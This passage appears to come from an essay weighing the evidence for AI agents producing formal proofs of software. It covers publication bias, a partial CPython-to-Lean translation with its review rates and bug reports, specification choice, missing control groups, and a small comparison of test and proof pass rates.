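Teams usually publish a large proof only after finishing it, so the record over-represents successful projects. Anthropic is a partial exception, since it mentions the failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem and is releasing specifications for the fuzz tests it could not prove. But an average over 239 successes still excludes the cost of the failures.

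*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes an unfinished attempt to copy CPython, the main implementation of Python, into Lean function by function. Claude Opus 5.5 writes each copy, which has to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before a second agent reviews the proofs. By November 2026 the project had 613,318 lines of Lean, but only 16% of CPython had passed review. The share was 35% for built-in types such as lists and 10% for the interpreter's core. The project had also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

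The choice of targets also matters, because some are easy to specify. "Does not crash" is a simple property, Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and cryptographers had defined secrecy and authentication long before AlphaProof Code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the harder task becomes choosing the right specification and model. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells that kind of expertise, but the faulty references in CLEVER support their argument.

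The records also lack a control group. Nobody asked a second team of agents to secure the same 123 libraries by testing and review alone, or measured how much more software the same tokens could have produced. The records also cover only one version of each program. A library changes many times a year, and each change may break a proof, so keeping software verified could take more work than verifying it once.

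*AI coding benchmarks need proofs, not just tests* reports a small experiment that makes the kind of comparison the projects lack. The experiment used the same 20 programming tasks with successive OpenAI and Claude models released up to April 2026. One prompt asked for a program, which was then tested, and another asked for a proof about a reference program. For every model, the pass rate was at least 75 percentage points lower for proofs. On CLEVER, agents built on models from the same period proved most of the programs that had sound specifications. The tasks were not the same, but much of the gap in proof success probably comes from letting the agents work with the compiler for longer, as happened with LEAP.
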